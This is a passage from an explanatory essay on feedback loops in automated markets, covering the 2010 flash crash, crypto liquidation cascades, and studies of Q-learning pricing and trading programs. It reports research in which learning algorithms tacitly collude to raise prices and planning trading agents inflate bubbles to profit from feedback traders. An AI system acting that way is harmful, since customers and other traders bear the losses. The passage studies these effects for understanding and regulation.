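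*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) estimates this kind of feedback using the same sum, with g as the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. The process is random, so a chain of events can end early even when g is high. According to *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), every chain eventually ends if g is at most 1, but a chain may grow forever if g is above 1.

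*Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes an estimate that, over a decade, nearly all price changes in S&P 500 futures were responses to earlier price changes and not to outside news. The 2010 program was selling in this market. Researchers disagree about how to make such estimates.

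## Trading rules that react to their own effects

Trading rules are prone to feedback because their orders change the prices and volumes that determine their next orders. The best-documented case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. US regulators could examine the trading records from that day second by second.

### The flash crash

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (staffs of the CFTC and SEC, 2010). The CFTC regulates US futures markets, and the SEC regulates share trading. Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. To protect the shares it held against further falls, the mutual fund company sold E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time.

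The company started its selling program at 2:32. Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade rapidly and seldom hold large positions. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 to 2:44. The price of the E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

With few other buyers, the high-frequency firms began trading the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. This trading raised the total volume, and the program sold faster because it kept its sales at 9% of volume.

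The program's own orders would have produced only a weak feedback loop. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of the volume it measures. It first sells 900, which raises the total volume to 10,900, so it next sells 981. Its sales settle at about 989 a minute, only 10% more than if it had excluded its own orders from the volume. The loop gain is 0.09, meaning that each contract sold leads the program to sell another 0.09. But if other traders resell each contract ten times, every sale adds 11 contracts to the volume, and the gain rises to 0.99. Sales would then climb toward 90,000 a minute, more than the whole order. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Albert Kyle concluded that the hot-potato trading sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

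By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and soon it was rising. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause. It kept selling until about 2:51, so it made most of its sales during the recovery.

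The fall in prices had also spread to individual shares, because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares at the same time. At about 2:45, many firms' automated systems stopped trading, as they were designed to do after a sharp price move. For some shares, this left only "stub quotes", which are offers to buy or sell at absurd prices that firms post to meet an obligation to quote. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

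Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The Dow Jones industrial average fell nearly 1,000 points at its worst and closed down 348, MarketWatch reported. The main indexes had been down more than 4% before the plunge and ended the day down about 3%. The exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, but they let sales at half price stand.

The company's earlier five-hour sale, in which its algorithms also took account of price and time, suggests that a few more measurements would have helped on May 6, even without a general world model. The price was falling steeply that day while the volume looked like healthy demand. The two sales aren't fully comparable, though, because the market was under unusual stress on May 6.

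### Disputes about the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the emphasis on one seller. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low point. CME called the orders legitimate and consistent with normal practice.

These figures are compatible with the regulators' account, but a seller's share of volume is a poor guide to its effect when much of the volume is the same contracts being traded back and forth. Net trading by investors who were building up or reducing lasting positions is a better guide. From 2:32 to 2:45, the sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers bought only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 sales were larger than the gap of 30,000, which makes the program a large part of the imbalance.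 Prices might still have fallen without it, because some of the buyers probably came in only after the price fell.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the relationship between price changes and what high-frequency traders bought and sold was the same during the crash on May 6 as in the three days before. The paper used records of more than 15,000 trading accounts and classed the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders, the group popularly suspected of causing the crash. These traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order of 75,000.

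The high-frequency programs worked as usual on May 6. They sold off their holdings quickly, as they did every day, but this time their trades fed into another program's rule. Testing either kind of program alone on ordinary days would not have revealed the problem. This study isn't fully independent of the official account. The researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators relied partly on an early version of their analysis.

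How the program placed its orders is also disputed. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data firm Nanex argued that the program never sold directly to waiting buyers, but only posted offers for others to accept. That would have put less pressure on the price. Researchers who studied the trades found that about half the orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

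In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market. He had used software to post large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice known as spoofing. The authorities alleged that his orders on May 6 contributed to the imbalance that led to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

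The plea doesn't establish that Sarao caused the crash, since he had used similar methods on many days when no crash followed. But spoofing is a good example of adversarial Goodhart, because a program that measures demand by counting waiting orders is easy to fool with orders that nobody intends to fill.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". That seems right, but nervous traders are a different kind of cause from a rule that sells faster because those traders are trading more.

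### Earlier losses from the same loop

In the 1980s many large investors used *portfolio insurance*, a rule for limiting losses by selling stock-index futures as prices fell. This can work for one fund if others are willing to buy. When many funds follow the rule, their sales lower prices, which triggers more sales. On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage loss. How much of the fall portfolio insurance caused is still disputed, partly because markets also crashed in countries where it was rare. The Dow took nearly two years to regain its earlier peak, but no recession followed.

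In August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within days, while the wider market barely moved. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple, similar strategy, which bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings and forced them to sell too. This theory fits the prices but is still an inference. If it is correct, the funds that sold during the fall and missed the rebound suffered the lasting losses.

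The funds could affect one another without being connected, or even knowing the others existed, because they had optimized similar measures on similar data and arrived at similar holdings.

Knight Capital's 2012 software error did more lasting damage than most of these cases, though it involved no optimization. Outside investors had to rescue the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

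### Forced selling in crypto markets

On October 10, 2025, after news about US tariffs, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and exchanges automatically closed billions of dollars of customers' positions. Most were in *perpetual futures*, contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a price with far more money than they put up.

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 as collateral for a $10,000 bet that a price will rise. A 10% fall would use up the collateral, so the exchange starts selling the position when the price has fallen 9%, while $100 is left to cover costs. If the price has fallen 12% by the time the sale goes through, the loss is $1,200 and someone else must cover the remaining $200.

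This margin rule is sensible for each account on its own, but it leaves out the effect of a forced sale on other accounts. The sale may lower the price and push those accounts to their limits, which is how a liquidation cascade starts.

Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover shortfalls like the missing $200. When the fund runs out, many exchanges use *auto-deleveraging*, which closes the positions of traders who bet correctly and are still solvent. The usual method ranks these traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage (the size of their bet relative to their collateral) and closes positions from the top of the list until the shortfall is covered. Chitra estimates that more than 95% of trading in perpetual futures happens on exchanges that rank traders this way. This method can close the top trader's entire position while leaving an almost identical one untouched.

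According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), several major exchanges used the procedure on October 10 and 11. The best data come from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes all its trades. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, in at least 40 rounds. To cover a shortfall of about $100 million left by losing traders, the exchange took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed.

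Better rules could reduce this excess, but Chitra proves that no such rule can fully protect an exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to its traders at once. Closing the biggest winners' positions restores solvency quickly, but these traders often pay the most in fees. Only a proportional rule, which takes the same fraction of profit from every winner, meets the paper's conditions for fairness. Some smaller exchanges already use this rule.

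### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the October cascade vary widely. AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025) put the total at more than $19 billion in 24 hours. The data firm Amberdata counted $9.89 billion in 14 hours on nine exchanges, with 70% of it in the 40 minutes from 20:50 UTC. One academic sample, in Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), contains only $1.05 billion of forced sales for the whole day.

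The counts cover different exchanges and different hours. Many exchanges publish only one or two forced closures per second, so their public data miss most of the closures in a crash. Even $19 billion is therefore probably too low. Hyperliquid accounted for about half of that total, although it had held only about 5% of the value of open crypto futures positions beforehand. Its traders may have been unusually exposed, but much of the difference is more likely due to Hyperliquid reporting every forced closure.

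These totals measure the size of the positions that exchanges closed, not the money lost. The trader in the example would add about $9,000 to the total but lose at most $1,000.

### How strong the loop was

Commercial accounts of the crash describe a chain reaction in which forced sales caused most of the later ones. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) checked this for bitcoin contracts on Hyperliquid by measuring how far a forced sale lowered the price and how much more selling a given fall in price forced. In the first half hour, a forced sale of $100 million lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced about $20 million of further sales. The gain of this feedback loop was therefore about 0.2, enough to enlarge a shock by a quarter, and it was lower before and after that half hour.

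This is far from a runaway loop, partly because Hyperliquid has a backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions instead of selling them on the open market. The backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling after the crash began, and $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without a backstop would have a higher loop gain.

A second, less convincing estimate of the gain is about 0.12. It treats the $644 million of forced sales that reached the market in the first half hour as the original shock, and compares that with the $733 million over the whole cascade. But automated sales can trigger one another within seconds, and this method counts any sales triggered in the first half hour as part of the shock, so it probably underestimates the gain.

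A third method infers the gain from the timing of forced sales, much like the estimates that attributed nearly all price changes in S&P 500 futures to earlier ones. It estimated a gain of about 0.56 even in a calm market, simply because forced sales tend to cluster. This is a good reason for caution about high estimates based on timing alone.

All three figures apply to a single exchange. Traders compare prices across exchanges, so a forced sale on one can lower the price on all of them and trigger sales elsewhere. Garcia Seuma did not measure this wider feedback loop, which could be much stronger.

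If the loop was weak, something else must explain the size of the crash. Garcia Seuma points to a large initial shock, many positions close to their limits, and the disappearance of buyers. By Amberdata's count, waiting orders to buy bitcoin futures within half a percent of the market price fell from $53.6 million at the start of the period to $0.17 million at 21:27. The same thing had happened to the E-mini in 2010. With so few buyers, an ordinary sale can cause a very large fall, even if it triggers no further sales.

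Prices bounced back quickly, though less completely than in 2010. AMINA Bank reported that bitcoin had recovered from $102,000 to $115,000 within days. A few months later it was below $80,000, but by then there were many other reasons for it to fall. Traders whose positions had been closed at the bottom gained nothing from the rebound. Binance, the largest exchange, paid customers $283 million in compensation after some of the tokens they had posted as collateral lost much of their value on its platform.

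Hyperliquid itself may have suffered more lasting harm. Chitra found that the value of open positions there was still down by nearly half at the end of November, while Binance and another competitor had recovered. Several commentators blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive auto-deleveraging. If they were right, the rule protected the exchange's solvency that evening but drove away much of its business.

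### Volatility targeting and AI adoption

Some investment funds adjust their holdings to keep the expected swings in their value constant, a strategy called volatility targeting. In its simplest form, a fund halves its holdings when its measure of volatility doubles. These sales can make prices swing more, which triggers further sales. In quiet periods the same rule leads funds to build up large holdings, so a long calm can leave the market more exposed to a sudden shock.

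Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, find a similar pattern of calm markets with a greater risk of rare, severe losses in a model of AI adoption. In their model, many investors rely on AI systems that make similar errors. The systems' predictions also influence the market they are predicting, and developers then retrain them on the results. The loop gain is

r = φρβ / λ′,

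where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their systems' signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into the value the systems are trying to predict, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price. If β is zero, similar errors make prices more volatile but the loop disappears.

Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in a crisis 18–54% larger. To test whether AI users make the same mistakes together, they used the quarterly holdings of 10,957 investment managers from 2013 to 2024. If AI users do, their returns should stay about as similar in a crisis as in calm periods. Under stress, the spread of returns was only 8% wider among the managers they classed as AI users, a difference that could be due to chance, and 41% wider among the other managers.

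That is suggestive, but quarterly data can't show what happens within a crash, and the period contains few crises. The estimate of φ is based on how similar managers' holdings had become, which could have other causes. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their estimate of β doesn't establish causation.

A more basic problem is that the paper describes λ in some places as price impact and in others as market depth, which are opposites, since orders move prices less in a deep market. According to the paper's formula, AI adoption lowers price impact, which would normally make a market more stable. But the model divides by λ′, so its estimate of the risk goes up. Until this is resolved, the range of 18–54% is weak evidence that AI has made markets more fragile.

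The model also includes damage that would outlast a crash. As investors rely on AI, their own judgment gets worse, so they can't easily go back to it even when their original reasons for adopting AI no longer apply. Psychologists have found that unused skills fade, including among people who work with automated systems, but how fast this happens to professional investors is an assumption of the model.

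## Algorithms that learn to collude, and what planning adds

The selling program of 2010 followed one rule throughout. Newer pricing and trading software often learns from its results while it runs, so it can develop strategies that nobody wrote. In simulations, even very simple learning algorithms have kept prices high together without exchanging messages or having any model of each other.

### How Q-learning works

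Each entry in a Q-learning table, Q(s, a), estimates the total profit that will follow if the program takes action a in situation s, with later profits counting for less than immediate ones. After each action, the program observes its profit, π, and the new situation, s′, and updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest experience counts. The discount factor, δ, sets how much a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. The last term is the highest entry among all the actions a′ the program could take in the new situation.

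Suppose two shops charge the same high price, and one of them uses Q-learning with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95. Keeping the price high earns $5 a day, so doing this forever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.95) = $100. The entry for cutting the price also happens to be $100. One day the program tries a cut and earns $8. The highest entry for the new situation, in which it has just undercut its rival, is only $90, because low profits have usually followed. The entry for cutting the price becomes

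0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 90) = 99.35.

The table now ranks the high price above the cut. If every cut had the same result, the entry for cutting would keep falling toward $93.50. The table records the rival's retaliation only as a lower number.

A Q-learner can therefore take account of the future without planning, and it ignores the future only if δ is zero. Learning is slow because information about later profits spreads back through the table one entry at a time.

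The program also has to try actions that currently look bad, or a wrong entry would never be corrected. A common method is to choose at random with some probability and otherwise take the action with the highest entry. This exploration costs money, so designers usually phase it out. Any errors left in the table by then can become permanent.

### Two sellers that stop competing

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learners set prices against each other, each representing a firm that sold a similar but not identical product. In every period, each Q-learner chose one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The situation it responded to was the pair of prices from the previous period. There were 225 possible pairs, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price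 in each situation. The Q-learners started with no information about customers or their rival.

In this game, the competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. With costs of 1, it is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.9. The paper measures collusion by the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm once behavior has settled, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. Full competition gives 0 and full collusion gives 1.

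Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades, running 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. Rounding could account for a little of this, since two firms that only rounded the competitive price up to the next available one would show a gain of about 12%.

Economists define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable, so high prices alone don't prove it. To test for such a scheme, the researchers waited until learning had finished, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue as they had learned to. Both had been charging 1.78, and the other program responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five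 to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

After one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both went even lower in the next period before prices recovered. This further drop makes sense as a punishment; a system drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot. The program that had made the cut also kept its price low, although its rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues conclude that it must at least anticipate the punishment, though any such anticipation consists only of entries in a table.

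The profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. In older laboratory experiments, people seldom colluded in groups of three and almost never in larger ones, though in some newer experiments they did about as well as the programs. Random changes in demand reduced the gain only to 70–80%. The biggest obstacle was a competitor that entered and left the market at random, which reduced the gain to below 60% and often made undercutting profitable.

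### Collusion or bad learning

Programs might also charge high prices because they have learned badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted their output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future, and so couldn't punish rivals. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, but Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy. Too little exploration is a likely cause, because a program that rarely explores may never discover that a lower price would earn more.

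Several of their results count against this explanation for their own programs. When they removed the programs' memory, profits fell to only slightly more than rounding would produce. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the profit gain fell to 16%. In the setting they studied most closely, both programs had learned the best possible response to each other in about half of the sessions, and a program's payoff was on average only 0.2% below the best it could have had. Collusion was also strongest with extensive exploration and a low learning rate, although taking either too far eventually reduced it. If too little exploration were the cause, more exploration should have lowered prices.

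The replies are strong but leave some doubts. The profit gain rose slightly as δ fell further below 0.35, contrary to theory, and the researchers attribute this to a side effect on learning. The programs also rarely responded optimally to price pairs that seldom occurred.

Customers pay the same high price either way, but the distinction affects how long that price lasts. A firm can earn more by replacing a program that is stuck in a mistake, but not by replacing one that already responds as well as possible.

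### How long learning takes

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Few managers would accept waiting that long and charging nearly random prices early on.

Calvano and colleagues point out that profits started to rise long before learning finished. Firms could also train their programs in simulation, where a session takes a few seconds. But when the researchers paired trained programs with rivals they had not trained against, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The gain then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though at five minutes a period that could still take many months.

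More efficient learning methods, which can update many similar entries at once instead of one, as basic Q-learning does, might shorten the learning time a great deal. The paper leaves open how fast such programs would learn to collude, so the speed objection is still serious for ordinary shops using simple Q-learning. It is weaker in financial markets, where millions of interactions can happen within days or even hours.

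### German gas stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, which publishes gas station prices that both researchers and pricing software can follow closely. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

The team had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behavior, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks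 came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming available.

Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station expecting higher profits might be more willing to pay for it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors than for those without, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations set better prices. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all of them had adopted than when none had.

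Where all the stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishments in the simulations, and it makes undercutting less attractive because the advantage disappears quickly.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Assad's 2020 draft, the increase was 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. The method also assumes that a brand's decision to adopt affects a station's margins only through the software. If headquarters changed its pricing policy at the same time, the estimate would include the effect of that change. The study is good evidence that pricing software can soften competition, but the software companies disclose little about how their products work, so outsiders can't tell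 whether the stations used anything like Q-learning.

### Software that pools rivals' data

Competitors can also coordinate through software that doesn't need to learn by trial and error. If they all send their data to the same company and accept its recommended prices, that company can coordinate their pricing, which competition lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In 2022 and 2023, more than 20 lawsuits accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software for apartment buildings, of enabling landlords to coordinate on higher rents. A January 2023 lawsuit made a similar claim about hotels in Las Vegas.

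In a case like this, investigators can look for contracts and shared data, and a court can order the sharing to stop. When separate Q-learners collude, there are no contracts or shared data to find. Clark and Ershov note that explicitly agreeing to fix prices through software is already illegal, but that in most countries a firm can legally adopt pricing software on its own, even if the programs then learn to keep prices high.

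The German results may include both kinds of coordination. Neighboring stations might have bought the same software from the same supplier, and the data don't show which ones did. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use.

### Traders that learn restraint

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market based on Albert Kyle's 1985 model. A few speculators learn the true value of an asset before other investors do. If the asset is worth more than its price, they all have a reason to buy, but their orders push the price up and leave less profit for each of them. Speculators who collude therefore trade less than they would if they competed.

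The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learners that could react only to recent prices and asset values. The Q-learners could not see each other's orders, and the price they saw also moved because of *noise traders*, people who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

When there was little noise, a surprising price was a fairly reliable sign that someone had traded too aggressively. The programs learned a *price-trigger strategy*, in which they traded with restraint until the price moved too far from its usual level, then all traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profit. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found similar behavior in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, where simulated sellers could not monitor each other perfectly. Low prices set off temporary price wars, and so could a fall in demand that no seller had caused.

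This strategy fails in a very noisy market, because a surprising price is usually just noise. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational speculators could not sustain it there, yet their Q-learners earned profits above the competitive level.

This happens because aggressive trades have more variable results. After a bad result, the program may stop making that kind of trade, and then it gets no further evidence that could correct its low estimate. After a good result, it keeps making such trades, so later results average out the good luck and there are more chances for a bad run. Over time, all the programs stop trading aggressively, and they all earn more. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

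Giving more weight to future profits strengthens collusion that depends on punishment but has little effect on accidental collusion. A higher learning rate, which makes programs forget old results sooner, strengthens the accidental kind. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* reports that profits were above the competitive level when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. So a regulator could not count on a noisy market to prevent collusion, and would miss the accidental kind if it searched only for punishment strategies. Both kinds of collusion make the market less liquid and prices less informative about what assets are worth.

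Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets more easily than results from experiments on people, since a program can't detect that it is in a laboratory and change its behavior. But the simulated market may still be unlike a real one, and the speculators in the first paper all used the same algorithm with the same settings. Little is known about which algorithms real firms use.

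*Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion about Q-learners. It models a single large Q-learner trading among rational investors. A good return raises the Q-learner's estimate of the benefit of buying, so it tends to buy more, which pushes the price up further and makes prices more volatile. But the rational investors can profit from its predictable habits, and it often takes the other side of trades they need to make to reduce their risks. On average, investors can end up better off despite the extra volatility. With only one Q-learner, collusion is impossible, so the result doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues.

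### The hot stove effect

Dropping a good action after bad luck has an older name, the *hot stove effect*, which Jerker Denrell and James March introduced in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

Suppose an investor can withdraw money from a fund now and receive 1, or leave it in. Staying pays 1.5 with a probability of 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1.2 on average, more than withdrawing. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 has the correct estimate of 1.2. Then the fund defaults once, and the estimate falls to 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.6. That is less than 1, so the Q-learner withdraws from then on. It gets no more data on what staying pays, so the estimate remains at 0.6.

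If the program later stayed by chance and the fund paid out, its estimate would rise to 1.05 and it would start staying again. The damage therefore depends on how often the program still explores. A lower learning rate also helps, but only somewhat. At a rate of 0.1, one default leaves the estimate at 1.08, and a second in a row lowers it to 0.97. Any two consecutive rounds have a 4% chance of both ending in default, so it won't take long for that to happen.

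Estimates that are too high don't last in the same way. After a success, the program's estimate is above 1.2, so the program keeps staying, and later defaults lower the estimate.

### The same fund with two kinds of AI

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, put Q-learners and language models into the same simulated investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose whether to redeem their shares early for 1 each. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay them, which leaves less for those who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

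2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. For θ = 0.6, the payoff from staying depends on the others as follows:

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

When θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77, the best choice is to do what everyone else does, as in a bank run. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both stable outcomes, although everyone is better off if all stay. Below that range redeeming is always better, and above it staying is always better.

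In the first version of the game, payoffs did not depend on chance. The Q-learners all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who expected each of the others to toss a coin would do the same. The language models, all copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528 (released in 2025), also chose correctly when θ was very low or very high. In between they split, despite having the same instructions. According to their written reasoning, some stayed because they expected the others to choose the best joint outcome. Those that redeemed expected the others to be cautious, assumed even odds or prepared for the worst.

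The second version added default risk. The fund's investments returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a guaranteed 2θ. The average return was unchanged, so in theory an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before.

The language models did almost exactly that. The Q-learners began to redeem far too often and kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays, and about 1.05 if all the other active investors redeem. So the Q-learners gave up money by redeeming, whatever the others did.

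Defaults at θ = 0.8 are rare enough that the Q-learners at first learned to stay. But with the learning rate of 0.1 that Anand and colleagues used, five defaults in a row would pull an estimate of 1.6 below 1. The chance of this in any given five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, so it is very likely to happen in a simulation that runs for many thousands of rounds. Because a default hits everyone who has stayed, their estimates fall together. Once some of them start redeeming, the payoff from staying gets worse for the rest.

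Further tests support this explanation. Anand and colleagues made defaults less severe by paying investors who stayed 0.75 instead of nothing, while keeping the average payoff the same. The point at which the Q-learners switched to staying fell by about 20 percentage points, and they no longer redeemed when staying was clearly better. Lower learning rates delayed the drift toward redeeming, but the researchers don't expect them to prevent it. The problem got worse when the fund could run out of cash, which made redeeming risky too, and the switching point rose to about 0.95.

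The same bias pushes a Q-learner toward whichever action has the steadier results, and who loses from that depends on the market. In the market of Dou and colleagues, it raised the programs' profits at other traders' expense, while in the fund it reduced the programs' own profits.

The comparison somewhat favors the language models, because their instructions included the payoff formula and the probability of default, whereas the Q-learners had to infer everything from experience. A version of the instructions in ordinary language, without the formula, produced similar results in the game without default risk, but it still supplied the numbers needed to work out the payoffs. So the experiment shows the benefit of an accurate model of the game, but not that language models would have learned one by themselves. It also tested only one language model, which is no longer recent.

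In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Kazinnik called language models the safer choice if the main goal is financial stability, which fits the results with default risk. Disagreement among the language models is a drawback when investors need to act together, but it could keep them from all leaving at once. When each investor instead received a slightly different private estimate of θ, the language models reasoned alike and behaved almost as theory predicts, while the Q-learners again redeemed too much if the estimates were imprecise.

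### Learners that plan

A program with a model of its market can also use that model against other people. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a second paper by the same three researchers, describes speculators that learn by reinforcement and have a planning module that predicts how their current trades will affect later conditions. Goldstein calls the earlier kind "reactive" Q-learning because it only responds to past results.

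The new market includes *feedback traders*, who buy when prices have risen and sell when they have fallen. It also includes arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to correct it. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $110. The planning programs buy heavily at the same time and push the price past $110. Feedback traders see the price rising and buy too, which takes it to $120. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back. Goldstein calls this a "crash-like reversal". The programs can also do the reverse, driving a price too low and then buying.

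This is harder to sustain than an agreement to trade with restraint. Once a bubble is large, each speculator can gain by selling before the others. If someone spoils the plan early, so that no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish them. The planning programs still coordinated without communicating, using a more elaborate form of the price trigger. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market much more fragile. The reactive Q-learners did not produce this pattern.

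A model would have reduced the harm in the fund. Even a simple record of how often the fund defaulted, and the payoffs in each case, would have shown that staying was worth more than redeeming. In the market with feedback traders, a model made the harm possible, because the profit came several steps after the purchases that set it up and depended on how other traders would react. Giving weight to later profits is evidently not enough to find such a scheme, since the Q-learners in the first trading study did so without finding one.

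The two experiments used different markets and different programs, so they don't show how much a planning module would help or hurt in any one market. The bubbles also form only when there are enough feedback traders to exploit. But the results are a good reason not to assume that adding a world model makes a system safer. The planning programs are still narrow optimizers. Their model covers prices and the traders who chase them, but not what happens to those traders after they lose their money.

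## Recommender systems and the people they rank for

Recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, appear to favor angry and divisive posts because people respond to them. Critics have also accused these systems of changing how their users behave, much as the planning traders in the last simulation made money by changing how other traders behaved. The evidence for this more complex problem is much weaker.

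### How a platform ranks a feed

Social media companies want advertising revenue and users who keep coming back, but they can't measure how much a single post contributes to either. Almost every large platform therefore ranks posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Engagement means a user's immediate actions, such as liking, commenting or continuing to watch, which companies can measure.

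The platform first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each one, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each kind of action, based largely on how similar users responded to similar posts. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, as on X. The platform then shows posts roughly in order of score, with some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed.

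In 2018 Facebook adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions". Leaving out the later adjustments, it was

score = affinity × sum of (weight × probability) over all types of action,

where affinity measures how close the user is to the person who posted. Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like and put comments in the same category as reshares. Suppose a user could see either of two posts with the same affinity:

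| Post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a comment (weight 30) | Chance of a reshare (weight 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.56 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 3% | 1% | 1.25 |

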